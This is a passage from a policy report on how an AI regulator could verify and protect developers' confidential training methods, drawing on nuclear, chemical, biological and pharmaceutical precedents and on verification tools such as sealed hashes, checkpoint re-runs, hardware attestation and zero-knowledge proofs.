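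The third attack began in October and reportedly disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days. ABC News' *European Commission warns EU Academy users of data leak after AI-driven cyberattack* (2026) adds that the attackers took names and email addresses from a training website. Nothing disclosed so far suggests that they reached AI developers' documents. But the attack took few resources by the standards of espionage. Politico reported that the attackers used ARTEX, a free AI hacking tool, and Martin cites an FBI warning that some intrusions using it went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

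A break-in does not always lead to a theft. In January 2024 an intruder got into a device connected to the system where the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, stored chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says investigators found no evidence that any data had left the system. CISA had encrypted all the data and kept the keys where that kind of intrusion could not reach them. An AI authority could do the same, but encryption would not stop an official who has permission to read the files from stealing them.

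These cases show that the risk is real, but not how large it is. Nobody reports on the regulators that kept their secrets safe, and the most skilled spies may never have been caught. The attackers in most of these cases also seem to have been less determined than those an archive of frontier training methods would attract. RAND's category for the most capable attackers covers operations equivalent to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. Leading countries save these operations for a handful of top priorities. A collection of files from all the leading developers might well be one of those priorities, even if a single developer's file might not.

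Protection at that level would severely restrict how an authority works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would keep the most sensitive methods in isolated buildings with no connection to outside networks, forbid remote work on them and restrict travel. Staff might have to live on site. Preparing this could take years and might require help from national security agencies.

They also recommend dividing secrets into compartments and letting nobody into more than one of the most sensitive. This would stop a single spy from stealing everything, but it conflicts with one of the main reasons for collecting declarations. An official needs to know what several developers do to recognise an unusual technique or explain why two similar models perform differently, so restricting each official to one company's methods would make the authority much less useful, though safer.

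### Would the methods have spread anyway?

One reply is that AI companies cannot keep their methods secret for long, so another copy adds little risk. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that people move between AI companies all the time and bring secrets with them. Companies could restrict what each employee knows, but then fewer people would work on each research problem, which could slow progress.

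Published research gives this reply some support. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used for Llama 3 or DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek had developed only five of the 17 listed for V3, so a company can build a leading open model largely from other people's published ideas.

Many of these ideas also took little compute to develop. The experiments for the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips, which is 1/250 of the 10²² FLOP at which the draft treaty starts to require approval. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no training compute, because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently and their inventors did not need to train whole models to test them. Barnett concludes that half of the innovations would still have been possible with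 only the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019. So a capable rival could plausibly rediscover many secrets without stealing them.

However, discovering a method can take more work than these estimates include. They cover the experiments in the final papers, but leave out unreported failures and often the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models. A thief who stole a full declaration, with its failed alternatives and large trials, would save all of that effort.

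The catalogue also includes only methods from open models, so they had already spread. It leaves out the secrets that matter here, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept to themselves. Rediscovering methods may be getting harder too. Among innovations that took significant compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If this continues, the typical one will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and researchers will typically use hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Small groups would then depend much more on leaks.

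People sometimes cite the short gap between leading models and their followers as further evidence that secrets do not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In late 2026, the best open models were still only months behind the leading ones. If better methods explained all of a six-month gap, they would be equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute if methods improve threefold a year, or 2.4 times as much if they improve sixfold. On this view, even a complete leak from one leading company would bring its followers forward by only half a year.

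But followers can also keep up by using more compute or by distilling the leaders' models, so their methods may be further behind than their products. In support of this, outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's 2026 models, which suggests that few people outside the company knew how efficient its methods had become.

Companies are also publishing less. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. But DeepSeek still describes its main techniques in public, so a regulator that holds the same description adds almost no risk. The reply is convincing for headline numbers and for named techniques that are already in the literature. It is much weaker for training code and for unpublished design choices and the reasons behind them. A moratorium would weaken it further, because governments would restrict the research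 and publication that normally spread methods.

### The risk of leaving the knowledge with companies

Without declarations, the same secrets would still exist in a few companies, each of which would decide how well to protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have the two lowest levels of security, which are meant to stop amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Protection against the strongest states might require government help. Officials who did not know that a company had found an exceptionally valuable method would have no particular reason to offer that help.

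A regulator could also miss a sudden improvement in efficiency that let a company stay below a compute threshold. If the company sold the resulting model, outside tests would eventually show how capable it was. If the company used the model only for its own research, the regulator might not find out until the company had used it to help develop a stronger one.

A company in this position would know before any government that the compute threshold had stopped working. Its executives could decide alone whether to warn anyone, and they would have a commercial reason to wait. Relying on them for that warning would itself concentrate power over AI.

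Giving one authority every leading developer's methods could concentrate power even more, especially if it can also stop training runs. No organisation has all of these methods today. A government that controlled the authority could combine the methods for its own AI project while forbidding everyone else to continue theirs. This would be less likely at a regulator answerable to independent courts and a parliament than at an international body controlled by a few powerful governments. But an international body would also need the information more, because its members could not rely on one another's regulators to notice a secret advance.

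The two dangers depend on different levels of detail. A warning that a developer has cut its compute needs sevenfold in large trials would give officials a reason to investigate and perhaps lower the threshold. A thief who read the same warning would learn only that such a method exists and is worth looking for, and would still need the design itself to use it.

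## How do other regulators protect the secrets they are given?

Regulators in other fields already have to look at secret designs. Nuclear and chemical inspectors usually leave the most sensitive documents at the site, while medicines regulators keep records of companies' secret processes in their own files. Both approaches have mostly worked, though insiders and governments have abused their access.

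### Nuclear design information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons accept its inspections under agreements that follow a standard model. The government declares "design information" about each facility to the agency, even if a private company runs the facility. This information covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location and layout, how nuclear material moves through it, and how the operator keeps track of that material.

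The IAEA model agreement limits this to the minimum the agency needs. Inspectors have to know where uranium could leave a plant unnoticed, but they rarely need to know what makes the plant efficient. If one step in the process involves commercial secrets, the government can ask for a separate accounting zone around that step. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

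Suppose a zone starts with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 500, ships 480 and ends with 118. Two kilograms are missing, and the inspectors have to decide whether measurement error could explain the difference. They can do this without learning how the secret step works.

Governments can also keep particularly sensitive drawings on their own premises and have the agency's staff examine them there, as long as the drawings remain available for further examination. The agency may not share what it learns with other governments, except for specific information that its Board of Governors, made up of member countries, needs for its work. By contrast, the draft moratorium treaty would require its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives.

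Uranium enrichment plants were a harder case because their centrifuges are both commercially valuable and useful for making weapons. In the early 1980s, the countries with such plants agreed with the agency on short, unannounced visits to the halls where the centrifuges run. Inspectors can look for changes to the pipework that would let the plant produce weapons-grade uranium, but they do not see inside the centrifuges.

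### The dispute over early declaration

Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency have argued more about when to declare a design than about who can read it. Under a 1976 rule, a country normally had to report a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains that this left the agency too little time to prepare its inspections, so in the early 1990s the agency asked countries to report a facility as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the new rule in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz.

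In March 2007 Iran announced that it would go back to the 180-day rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025) reports that Iran then withheld updated designs for a reactor at Arak, and later argued that the old rule had allowed it to build an enrichment plant at Fordow without telling the agency until September 2009. The agency maintains that a country cannot change the rule on its own. Yet in 2009 its legal adviser found it difficult to conclude that withholding the reactor designs was in itself a breach of the safeguards agreement. As of January 2025, the board had not formally found Iran in noncompliance over any of these delays.

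Iran stopped applying the newer rule again in 2021. On 12 June 2025 it declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day. The inspection never took place, because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on the day it was planned. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, and had not seen the design plans. A declaration is of little use if nobody can visit the site. The agency's report was confidential, but Reuters had seen it by the day it came out. Anything that goes to dozens of governments is likely to reach the press, so it matters that these reports do not contain centrifuge drawings.

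An authority supervising exempted training runs would face the same choice of deadline. If developers declared their methods just before training, inspectors would have to read a large code base while thousands of chips sat idle. If they declared them when they first decided on the run, the declaration would probably be out of date by the time training began, because developers keep testing techniques until late in the process. To address this problem, the nuclear rules also require notice of relevant changes early enough for inspectors to adjust. That duty has been hard to enforce too. Crisis Group quotes an IAEA complaint that Iran made a substantial change at Fordow, affecting the production of highly enriched uranium, without informing the agency in advance. The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation called the report "incorrect".

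### Chemical plants and managed access

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a similar problem with ordinary factories, many of which use chemicals that could also go into weapons. Governments collect information from these factories and declare to the OPCW where they are, which listed chemicals they handle, the approximate quantities and the purpose, but not the recipes. Other member governments routinely receive the declarations, so a company's main protection at this stage is how little it has to disclose.

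Inspectors see much more than the forms contain, and strict rules apply to what they learn. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows staff to read confidential material only if they need it for their work. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see its information. Plans and photographs that inspectors need only at one factory can stay locked up there. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it is unrelated to chemical weapons, and their reports can contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex forbids them to reveal secrets even after that. The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* notes that the annex is as binding as the treaty's articles.

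The organisation also grades information by sensitivity. Its guidance for member governments, OPCW (2008), tells officials to consider how much damage disclosure could cause and how much advantage it could give someone else. On either test, the parameter count of the invented model Larch would get a low grade, while the trial results that led its developer to choose 256 experts would get a high one.

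The strongest tool in the treaty is the challenge inspection, which a member can request at short notice for any site in another member's territory. It could take inspectors into a factory full of secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. The treaty's answer is "managed access", in which the inspectors and the host government negotiate what the inspectors will see. Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the host can:

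- remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers;
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the substances they break down into, are present;
- let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host must then make every reasonable effort to show, by other means, that whatever it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. Suppose a company makes a pesticide with a secret catalyst, and another country suspects that the factory produces nerve agent. The company could cover the control panels and let inspectors test the residue in the pipes for nerve agents alone. The test would show whether the residue contained nerve agents but would not identify the catalyst. If inspectors still suspected a covered machine,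 the company could lift part of the cover or let one of them look from the doorway.

Some countries add further protections. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security limits challenge inspections to 84 hours unless both sides agree to more, and officials need either the owner's consent or a warrant. In 1993, before the treaty came into force, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that some trade-off between verification and protecting trade secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk to their secrets by preparing in advance.

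The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections at industrial sites, and chemical companies have largely come to accept them. But no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so the most demanding form of managed access has hardly been tested outside practice exercises. Nobody knows how well it would work against a government that was hiding something.

The best-known leak from the OPCW was an internal assessment of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, which appeared on a website in 2019. It did not involve trade secrets. An inquiry found that two former officials had failed to protect confidential information, according to OPCW (2020). Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties* quotes the investigators as calling the breaches "deliberate and premeditated". One of the two had left in August 2018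 but kept approaching staff for access to the investigation. Their supporters see them as whistleblowers who objected to the organisation's conclusions. Either way, secrecy agreements did not stop people who believed they had a good reason to break them. An AI inspector might also feel justified in breaking one if they thought a dangerous training run was about to be approved.

A company that loses a secret through such a leak has little recourse against the organisation. The annex lets the Director-General discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution, but it exempts the organisation from liability for their breaches. An AI developer would probably want better terms from a verifying body that could read its training code.

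### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. The proposed system included annual declarations of facilities that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, investigations of suspected violations, and visits to facilities not under suspicion. The American pharmaceutical industry's trade association accepted the declarations and investigations but objected to the visits.

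The industry's concern was reasonable. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment, and a company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe that an inspector could carry away in a tiny sample. Companies became more wary after a poorly handled trial visit to a Pfizer facility in 1994, coordinated by the State Department. The US government could not exempt them because, as NTI points out, arms control treaties have to apply equally to all members. It would have had to accept at American plants any inspections it wanted at Russian or Iranian ones.

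On 25 July 2001 the chief US negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol, warning that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*), leaving the convention without inspections.

Commercial secrecy was only part of the explanation for this. Mahley denied that industry lobbying had decided the matter, and the first objection in the US statement was that the protocol would not improve verification. Among other serious disputes, SIPRI mentions that Iran and some other countries rejected the continued existence of multilateral export controls. But the objections about secrecy and effectiveness were connected. Companies had asked for managed access, which weakened the proposed inspections, and weaker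 inspections made it easier for officials to argue that the protocol was not worth the risk to secrets. Negotiators of an AI agreement could face the same problem if each concession to developers makes the declarations less informative.

### Spying through inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission called UNSCOM to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Some of its staff and much of its equipment came from national governments. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. The accusation turned out to be partly true, though it also suited Iraq's government, which had weapons programmes to hide.

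In early 1999, American newspapers reported two operations that intercepted Iraqi communications. In one, called Shake the Tree, commercial scanners picked up radio messages between Iraqis who were hiding weapons from inspectors. Gellman reported in the *Washington Post* that UNSCOM's top leaders knew about this operation, which at least served the inspections. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that in the other, the American technicians who installed remote cameras to monitor Iraqi sites hid antennas in the system to intercept communications between Iraqi military commanders. UNSCOM did not know about this operation, which had nothing to do with its mandate. The US government had confirmed the earlier reports about radio interception but declined to comment on the report about the antennas.

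The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM's inspectors to return to Iraq. Iraq had stopped cooperating in October 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff that December, just before American and British air strikes. Arms Control Today wrote that the reports might have "fatally undermined" the commission's credibility. Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, reported that UN officials worried the uproar could jeopardise other disarmament work. UNSCOM's inspectors never went back. The Security Council replaced the commission with a weaker body, which at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies, as the Council on Foreign Relations explains. Inspections did not resume until late 2002.

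Under the draft moratorium treaty, the United States and China would have good reason to suspect each other's monitoring equipment. Letting both sides take the equipment apart before installation would help them detect hidden devices, but it would not stop an inspector who reads a rival's training code from passing on what they learn to their own government.

### Drug master files

Medicines regulators read companies' secrets in full but keep them from other companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with drug master files. Suppose a small chemical firm makes an ingredient by a secret process and sells it to a company that makes pills. The FDA needs to know the process before it can approve the pill, but the firm does not want its customer to know it, because the customer could then make the ingredient itself.

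The firm therefore sends a description of the process directly to the FDA and gives its customer a letter of authorisation. When the customer applies for approval of the pill, it refers to the file without seeing the contents, and the letter allows the FDA's reviewers to open it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Drug master files* (2013) sets out this procedure, and an FDA guideline gives the practical details. If reviewers find a problem, they explain it fully to the firm but tell the customer only the general subject. Johnson (2026), an FDA supervisor, explains that the law does not require such files and that the agency cannot access one without a letter of authorisation. The FDA normally reviews a file only when an application depends on it.

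This would suit AI companies that build on one another's work. Willow, the invented medical model, uses a new form of attention. If its developer had licensed that method from a specialist supplier as finished software, the supplier could file the design with the authority, and the developer could refer to that filing in Willow's application. The AI Act has a loose equivalent in which the AI Office can ask for a model's training techniques, but the firms that build products on the model cannot.

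But drug master files don't reduce the danger of one body holding everyone's secrets, since the FDA holds thousands of these files. The agency relies on ordinary legal protections, including criminal penalties for officials who reveal trade secrets. The drug industry has trusted this arrangement for decades, which is probably the best evidence that a regulator can keep rival companies' methods secret. Insiders have still abused the agency's information. In 2011 an FDA chemist pleaded guilty to trading shares on confidential news about drug approvals, and the trades had made about $3.7 million. The case didn't involve manufacturing processes, but someone with access to unpublished training methods would have similar opportunities to profit.

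### When disclosure is a taking of property

American companies have some protection if the government decides to reveal their secrets. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, from 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides approved. The agency could use some of the data when considering competitors' products and disclose some to the public. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

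The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property. It reasoned that a secret is valuable because its owner can keep others from using it, so disclosure destroys the property. Whether Monsanto was entitled to compensation depended on what the law had allowed when it submitted each set of data:

| Date of submission | Legal position at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
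| Before 22 October 1972 | No explicit guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA had to keep data marked as trade secrets confidential | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Law openly allowed some use and disclosure | No |

Companies that submitted data after 1978 knowingly accepted the conditions in return for permission to sell. Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data, thinking that publishing them would also be a taking. Even for the middle period, the Court would not block disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

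A US law on AI declarations would therefore need to state from the start who could see them. If Congress guaranteed confidentiality and later let an international body read the files, developers could claim compensation, possibly in large sums. Their claim would be much weaker if the original law had mentioned that body.

The law limits what a government can demand in exchange for access to a market. In 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. The judges considered this a taking of property even though the companies wanted to keep selling cigarettes there. A law that keeps declarations confidential is easier to defend than one that allows publication.

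The 1978 pesticide law also let the public see health and safety data but generally kept manufacturing processes secret. An AI law could likewise make safety test results public and keep training methods confidential. Compensation can repay a company for a lost secret, but it can't stop others from using the method. The constitutional rule also applies to American authorities, not to a foreign regulator or a verifying body.

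### Where the comparison fails

A secret is less dangerous to share if using it requires things that are hard to get. Nuclear and pharmaceutical secrets usually meet this condition, while training methods often do not:

| Secret | What someone who learned it would still need |
|---|---|
| Reactor design | Fuel, large specialised components and years of construction |
| Centrifuge design | Special materials, precision factories and uranium |
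| Process for making a drug | A factory, and official approval before selling the drug |
| Training method | Chips, data and engineers, which rival developers already have |

If an inspector remembers a training method, a rival developer could use it in its next training run, whereas remembering a reactor's layout would not enable the inspector to build one.

Centrifuges are the closest nuclear parallel. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and later sold the technology to other countries, including Iran. The theft did lasting damage, but Pakistan still needed years of work and a network of foreign suppliers to enrich uranium. The theft helps explain why centrifuge owners insisted that inspectors not look inside the machines.

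Nuclear inspectors can respect that condition because uranium does not appear or vanish inside a secret process, so they can weigh what goes in and what comes out. AI training has no such fixed relation between input and output, since a better method gets more capability out of the same compute. An inspector who counted the operations in a training run and tested the finished model could tell that the developer had been unusually efficient, but not which technique was responsible or whether it was on an approved list.

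Managed access also protects a secret only when inspectors don't need to see it. A chemical company can cover its catalyst because the inspectors are looking for something else. AI inspectors who wanted to know only how much compute a cluster had used could likewise let the developer hide its training code. But if they had to decide whether the code contained an unapproved technique, they would need to read the part the developer most wanted to hide.

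## Can a regulator check methods without keeping a copy?

Hackers cannot steal a training method from an authority that never holds a copy. Officials can still check the method by reading it on the developer's premises, or by having the developer prove particular facts about it mathematically. Reading is possible today, but the inspectors learn the secret. They learn much less from mathematical proofs, though most of the techniques are not ready for a full-sized training run.

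### Reading the code on site

In the simplest arrangement, the developer gives inspectors a room, a computer that can display the training code but not copy it, and time with the engineers who wrote it. The draft moratorium treaty would have inspectors read code in roughly this way. Inspectors can ask why a piece of code exists, look up the trial runs behind it, and notice things that no form covered.

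Most of the cost is staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic. Doing as much at six companies twice a year would take about 330 person-weeks a year, or roughly seven full-time inspectors. A government can easily pay for that, though finding seven people with the right skills may be harder.

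Inspectors would still remember what they read. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says the organisation limits this risk among its own staff by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Outsiders may also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of the organisation's access keys for public models this year and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

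Inspectors who only read a code base also cannot tell whether the developer trained the model with it or showed them a tidied version. If they come back a year later, they need something to compare the code with.

### Sealed records

A developer can file a sealed record with the regulator instead of a copy. It runs the document describing its methods through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and files only the fingerprint. Anyone who has the document can recalculate the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly work out an unknown document from its fingerprint. If an official later challenges the developer, the developer shows the document and the official checks that its fingerprint matches the one on file.

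Suppose the developer of the invented model Larch wants to seal one fact, that each layer has 256 experts. A toy hash function could be to square a number, divide by 9,973 and keep the remainder. The developer first writes a random four-digit number, 7391, after the 256:

2567391² divided by 9,973 leaves a remainder of 9,633

The developer files 9,633 in March. In October an official asks how many experts Larch has, and the developer shows the answer, 256, and the random number, 7391. The official repeats the calculation and gets 9,633. If the developer had changed its answer to 64 and kept the same random number, the remainder would have been 1,287, and the official would have known something was wrong.

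Without the random number, an official who suspected the answer was 64, 128 or 256 could calculate all three fingerprints and see which one matched.

This toy function is too weak for real use because many records share each fingerprint. A dishonest developer could discover that 642602² also leaves 9,633, then claim to have sealed 64 experts and the random number 2602. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has found two files that share one.

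Sealing requires almost no resources. The fingerprint of Larch's entire code base would be 64 characters long. The developer could also fingerprint every file separately and then fingerprint the list of fingerprints, so that it could later open the router file and leave the rest sealed. For decades, software companies have used hash functions to check files, but no AI law in force requires a sealed record of training methods.

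A sealed record proves only that the developer has not rewritten the document since filing it. The developer could seal a false account and later open it unchanged. It could also refuse to open the record, or say that it had lost the random number, so a law would have to penalise both.

Sealing is more useful when inspectors do it themselves. They could read Larch's code on site, calculate the fingerprint, and take away only those 64 characters. A different team could visit a year later and confirm that it was looking at the same code.

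### Re-running samples of the training

To check whether the declared code produced the finished model, inspectors could repeat parts of the training. Suppose Larch's developer saves 1,000 checkpoints at regular intervals and files a fingerprint of each one as it goes, along with fingerprints of the code and data. Inspectors later choose some of the intervals at random, load the checkpoint at the start of each, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The developer can't tailor its records to the test, because it filed the fingerprints before anyone chose the intervals.

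The inspectors would do this on machines that both sides have examined and that have no outside connection. The developer could watch them wipe the machines afterwards. The inspectors would only need to learn whether each interval matched.

The chance of catching a cheat depends on how much of the run the developer falsified:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Here f is the falsified share of the intervals and n is the number that inspectors choose. Checking 20 intervals takes 2% of the original compute, about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Larch's pretraining. If the developer falsified a tenth of the run, inspectors would catch it about 88% of the time with 20 checks. If it falsified a hundredth, they would catch it only 18% of the time. To reach 95%, they would need about 300 checks, or 30% of the original compute. This weakness is serious because a small amount of reinforcement learning can greatly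 change particular abilities. Inspectors would probably have to check the later stages of training much more densely than pretraining.

Storage adds to the cost. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of Larch's weights takes 1.6 terabytes, so 1,000 checkpoints would fill at least 1.6 petabytes.

The same code can give slightly different results on a second run, which makes checking harder. Chips round their numbers, so adding them in a different order changes the last digits, and the differences grow over many steps. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a developer could exploit that tolerance to cheat. Developers can instead force the chips to work in a fixed order. DeepSeek has described the resulting slowdown as minimal, and Thinking Machines, another developer, has put it at 5%. It might be higher on other companies' systems. Repeatable training therefore exists, but the inspection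 procedure that would use it is still at the research stage.

Even a perfect match does not show whether the code contains an unapproved technique, so somebody still has to read the code. Inspectors would also have to check the starting point, because every later interval could match even if the first checkpoint had been distilled from a competitor's model.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware could record which code ran during training. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a meeting on verifying AI development, describes security features in modern processors and some AI chips that can provide proof that nobody has tampered with the code they run. In this process, called remote attestation, a security component takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads, then signs it with a secret key that authenticates the hardware. An official compares this fingerprint with the one inspectors took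 when they read the code. A match is good evidence that the machine loaded the same code, and the official doesn't need to see the code again.

Companies already use attestation when they run models. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes how Google's Private AI Compute service gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation. Anthropic published a scheme with the security firm Pattern Labs in 2025. Because the attestation features come with the chips, they should add much less computation than a mathematical proof does. Covering a training run on tens of thousands of chips would still be a large engineering project, and chips without the features would need replacing.

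The official also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Under a treaty, China and the United States would each have to trust security components in the other's chips. A developer also keeps the machines in its own building, where it has plenty of time to attack them physically. And attestation covers only the software that the component measures. If Larch's training program reads its number of experts from a separate settings file, a matching fingerprint for the program doesn't show how many experts the model has.

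### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a trusted machine. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) defines such a proof as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing any additional information.

Suppose Larch's developer has sealed the model's active parameter count and its number of training tokens, and the EU wants to know whether six times their product is below 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could prove that it is without revealing either number. Such a proof is easy to produce, but the developer could have sealed false numbers. To rule that out, the proof would have to cover the training itself, which for Larch means 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

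Researchers have recently made progress in proving which model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on 2 November 2026, presents FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT. Without such proof, a user who sends a question to a model over the internet can't tell which model replied. The provider might have substituted a cheaper one, or an attacker might have altered the answer.

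FlashProve works in three steps, for which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the figures:

1. The provider commits to the model's weights, much as in a sealed record. This takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests. Users download a commitment of 6.5 megabytes.
2. For each answer, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced it. One H100 chip with 24 processor cores handles about 110 tokens per second, so a request of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds. The proof is about 19 megabytes.
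3. The user checks the proof against the commitment, which takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion total parameters and about 17 billion active. It needed about 72 times as much chip time as ordinary software running the same model, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Earlier systems often needed more than a thousand times as much. The team also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol is sound and leaks nothing. Anthropic cautions that the protocol in the paper, the Lean version and the running software might not match exactly.

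With a 72-fold overhead, proving every answer would take too much computation, but a regulator could demand proofs for a sample chosen after the answers were given. Proving one answer in 10,000 would add about 0.7% to the computation. Officials could use these proofs to confirm that the model on sale was the one evaluators had tested. Anthropic thinks such proofs could become one of the tools for verifying limits on the pace of AI development.

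But a proof of which model answered doesn't show how that model was trained. A FlashProve proof would be equally valid whether the developer had trained the weights by an approved method, distilled them from a rival's model or stolen them. It would also give an official no information about the training compute.

Proofs about training are much less advanced. Earlier systems covered only small adjustments to existing models, and many only approximated the chips' arithmetic. If a proof of training had the same overhead as FlashProve, a run like DeepSeek-V3's, which took 54 days, would occupy the same cluster for more than ten years. Frontier developers might accept an overhead of a few per cent.

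| Option | What it can prove | What it leaks | Main cost | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on site | What the code does, and often why | Whatever inspectors remember | Weeks of expert time | Some developers allow it |
| Sealed record | Nobody has changed the document since filing | Nothing useful until the developer opens it | Negligible | Mature, but no AI law asks for it |
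| Re-running samples | The declared code and data produced the sampled steps | Little, if the machines are secure | 2% of compute or more, plus storage | Research |
| Secure hardware | A machine loaded code with a given fingerprint | The fingerprint | Suitable chips and engineering | Companies use it to run models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | One stated fact | Only that the fact is true | 72 to 94 times the chip time in FlashProve | Prototype for answers, impractical for frontier training |

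### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For now, an authority that wants to understand an unpublished method has to send people to read about it. The best example is METR's recent work at Anthropic. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and held about fifteen interviews. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what else it saw, which includes measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

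Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main benchmark evidence, Anthropic's version of the ECI, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

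METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An official who watched only the size of Anthropic's training runs would therefore have missed a doubling in the speed of progress.

The visit also revealed a difference between what Anthropic had published and what it believed, which outsiders could not have learned from the public report alone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public risk report in August put the speedup of its research at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"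 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

Other readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions covered key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

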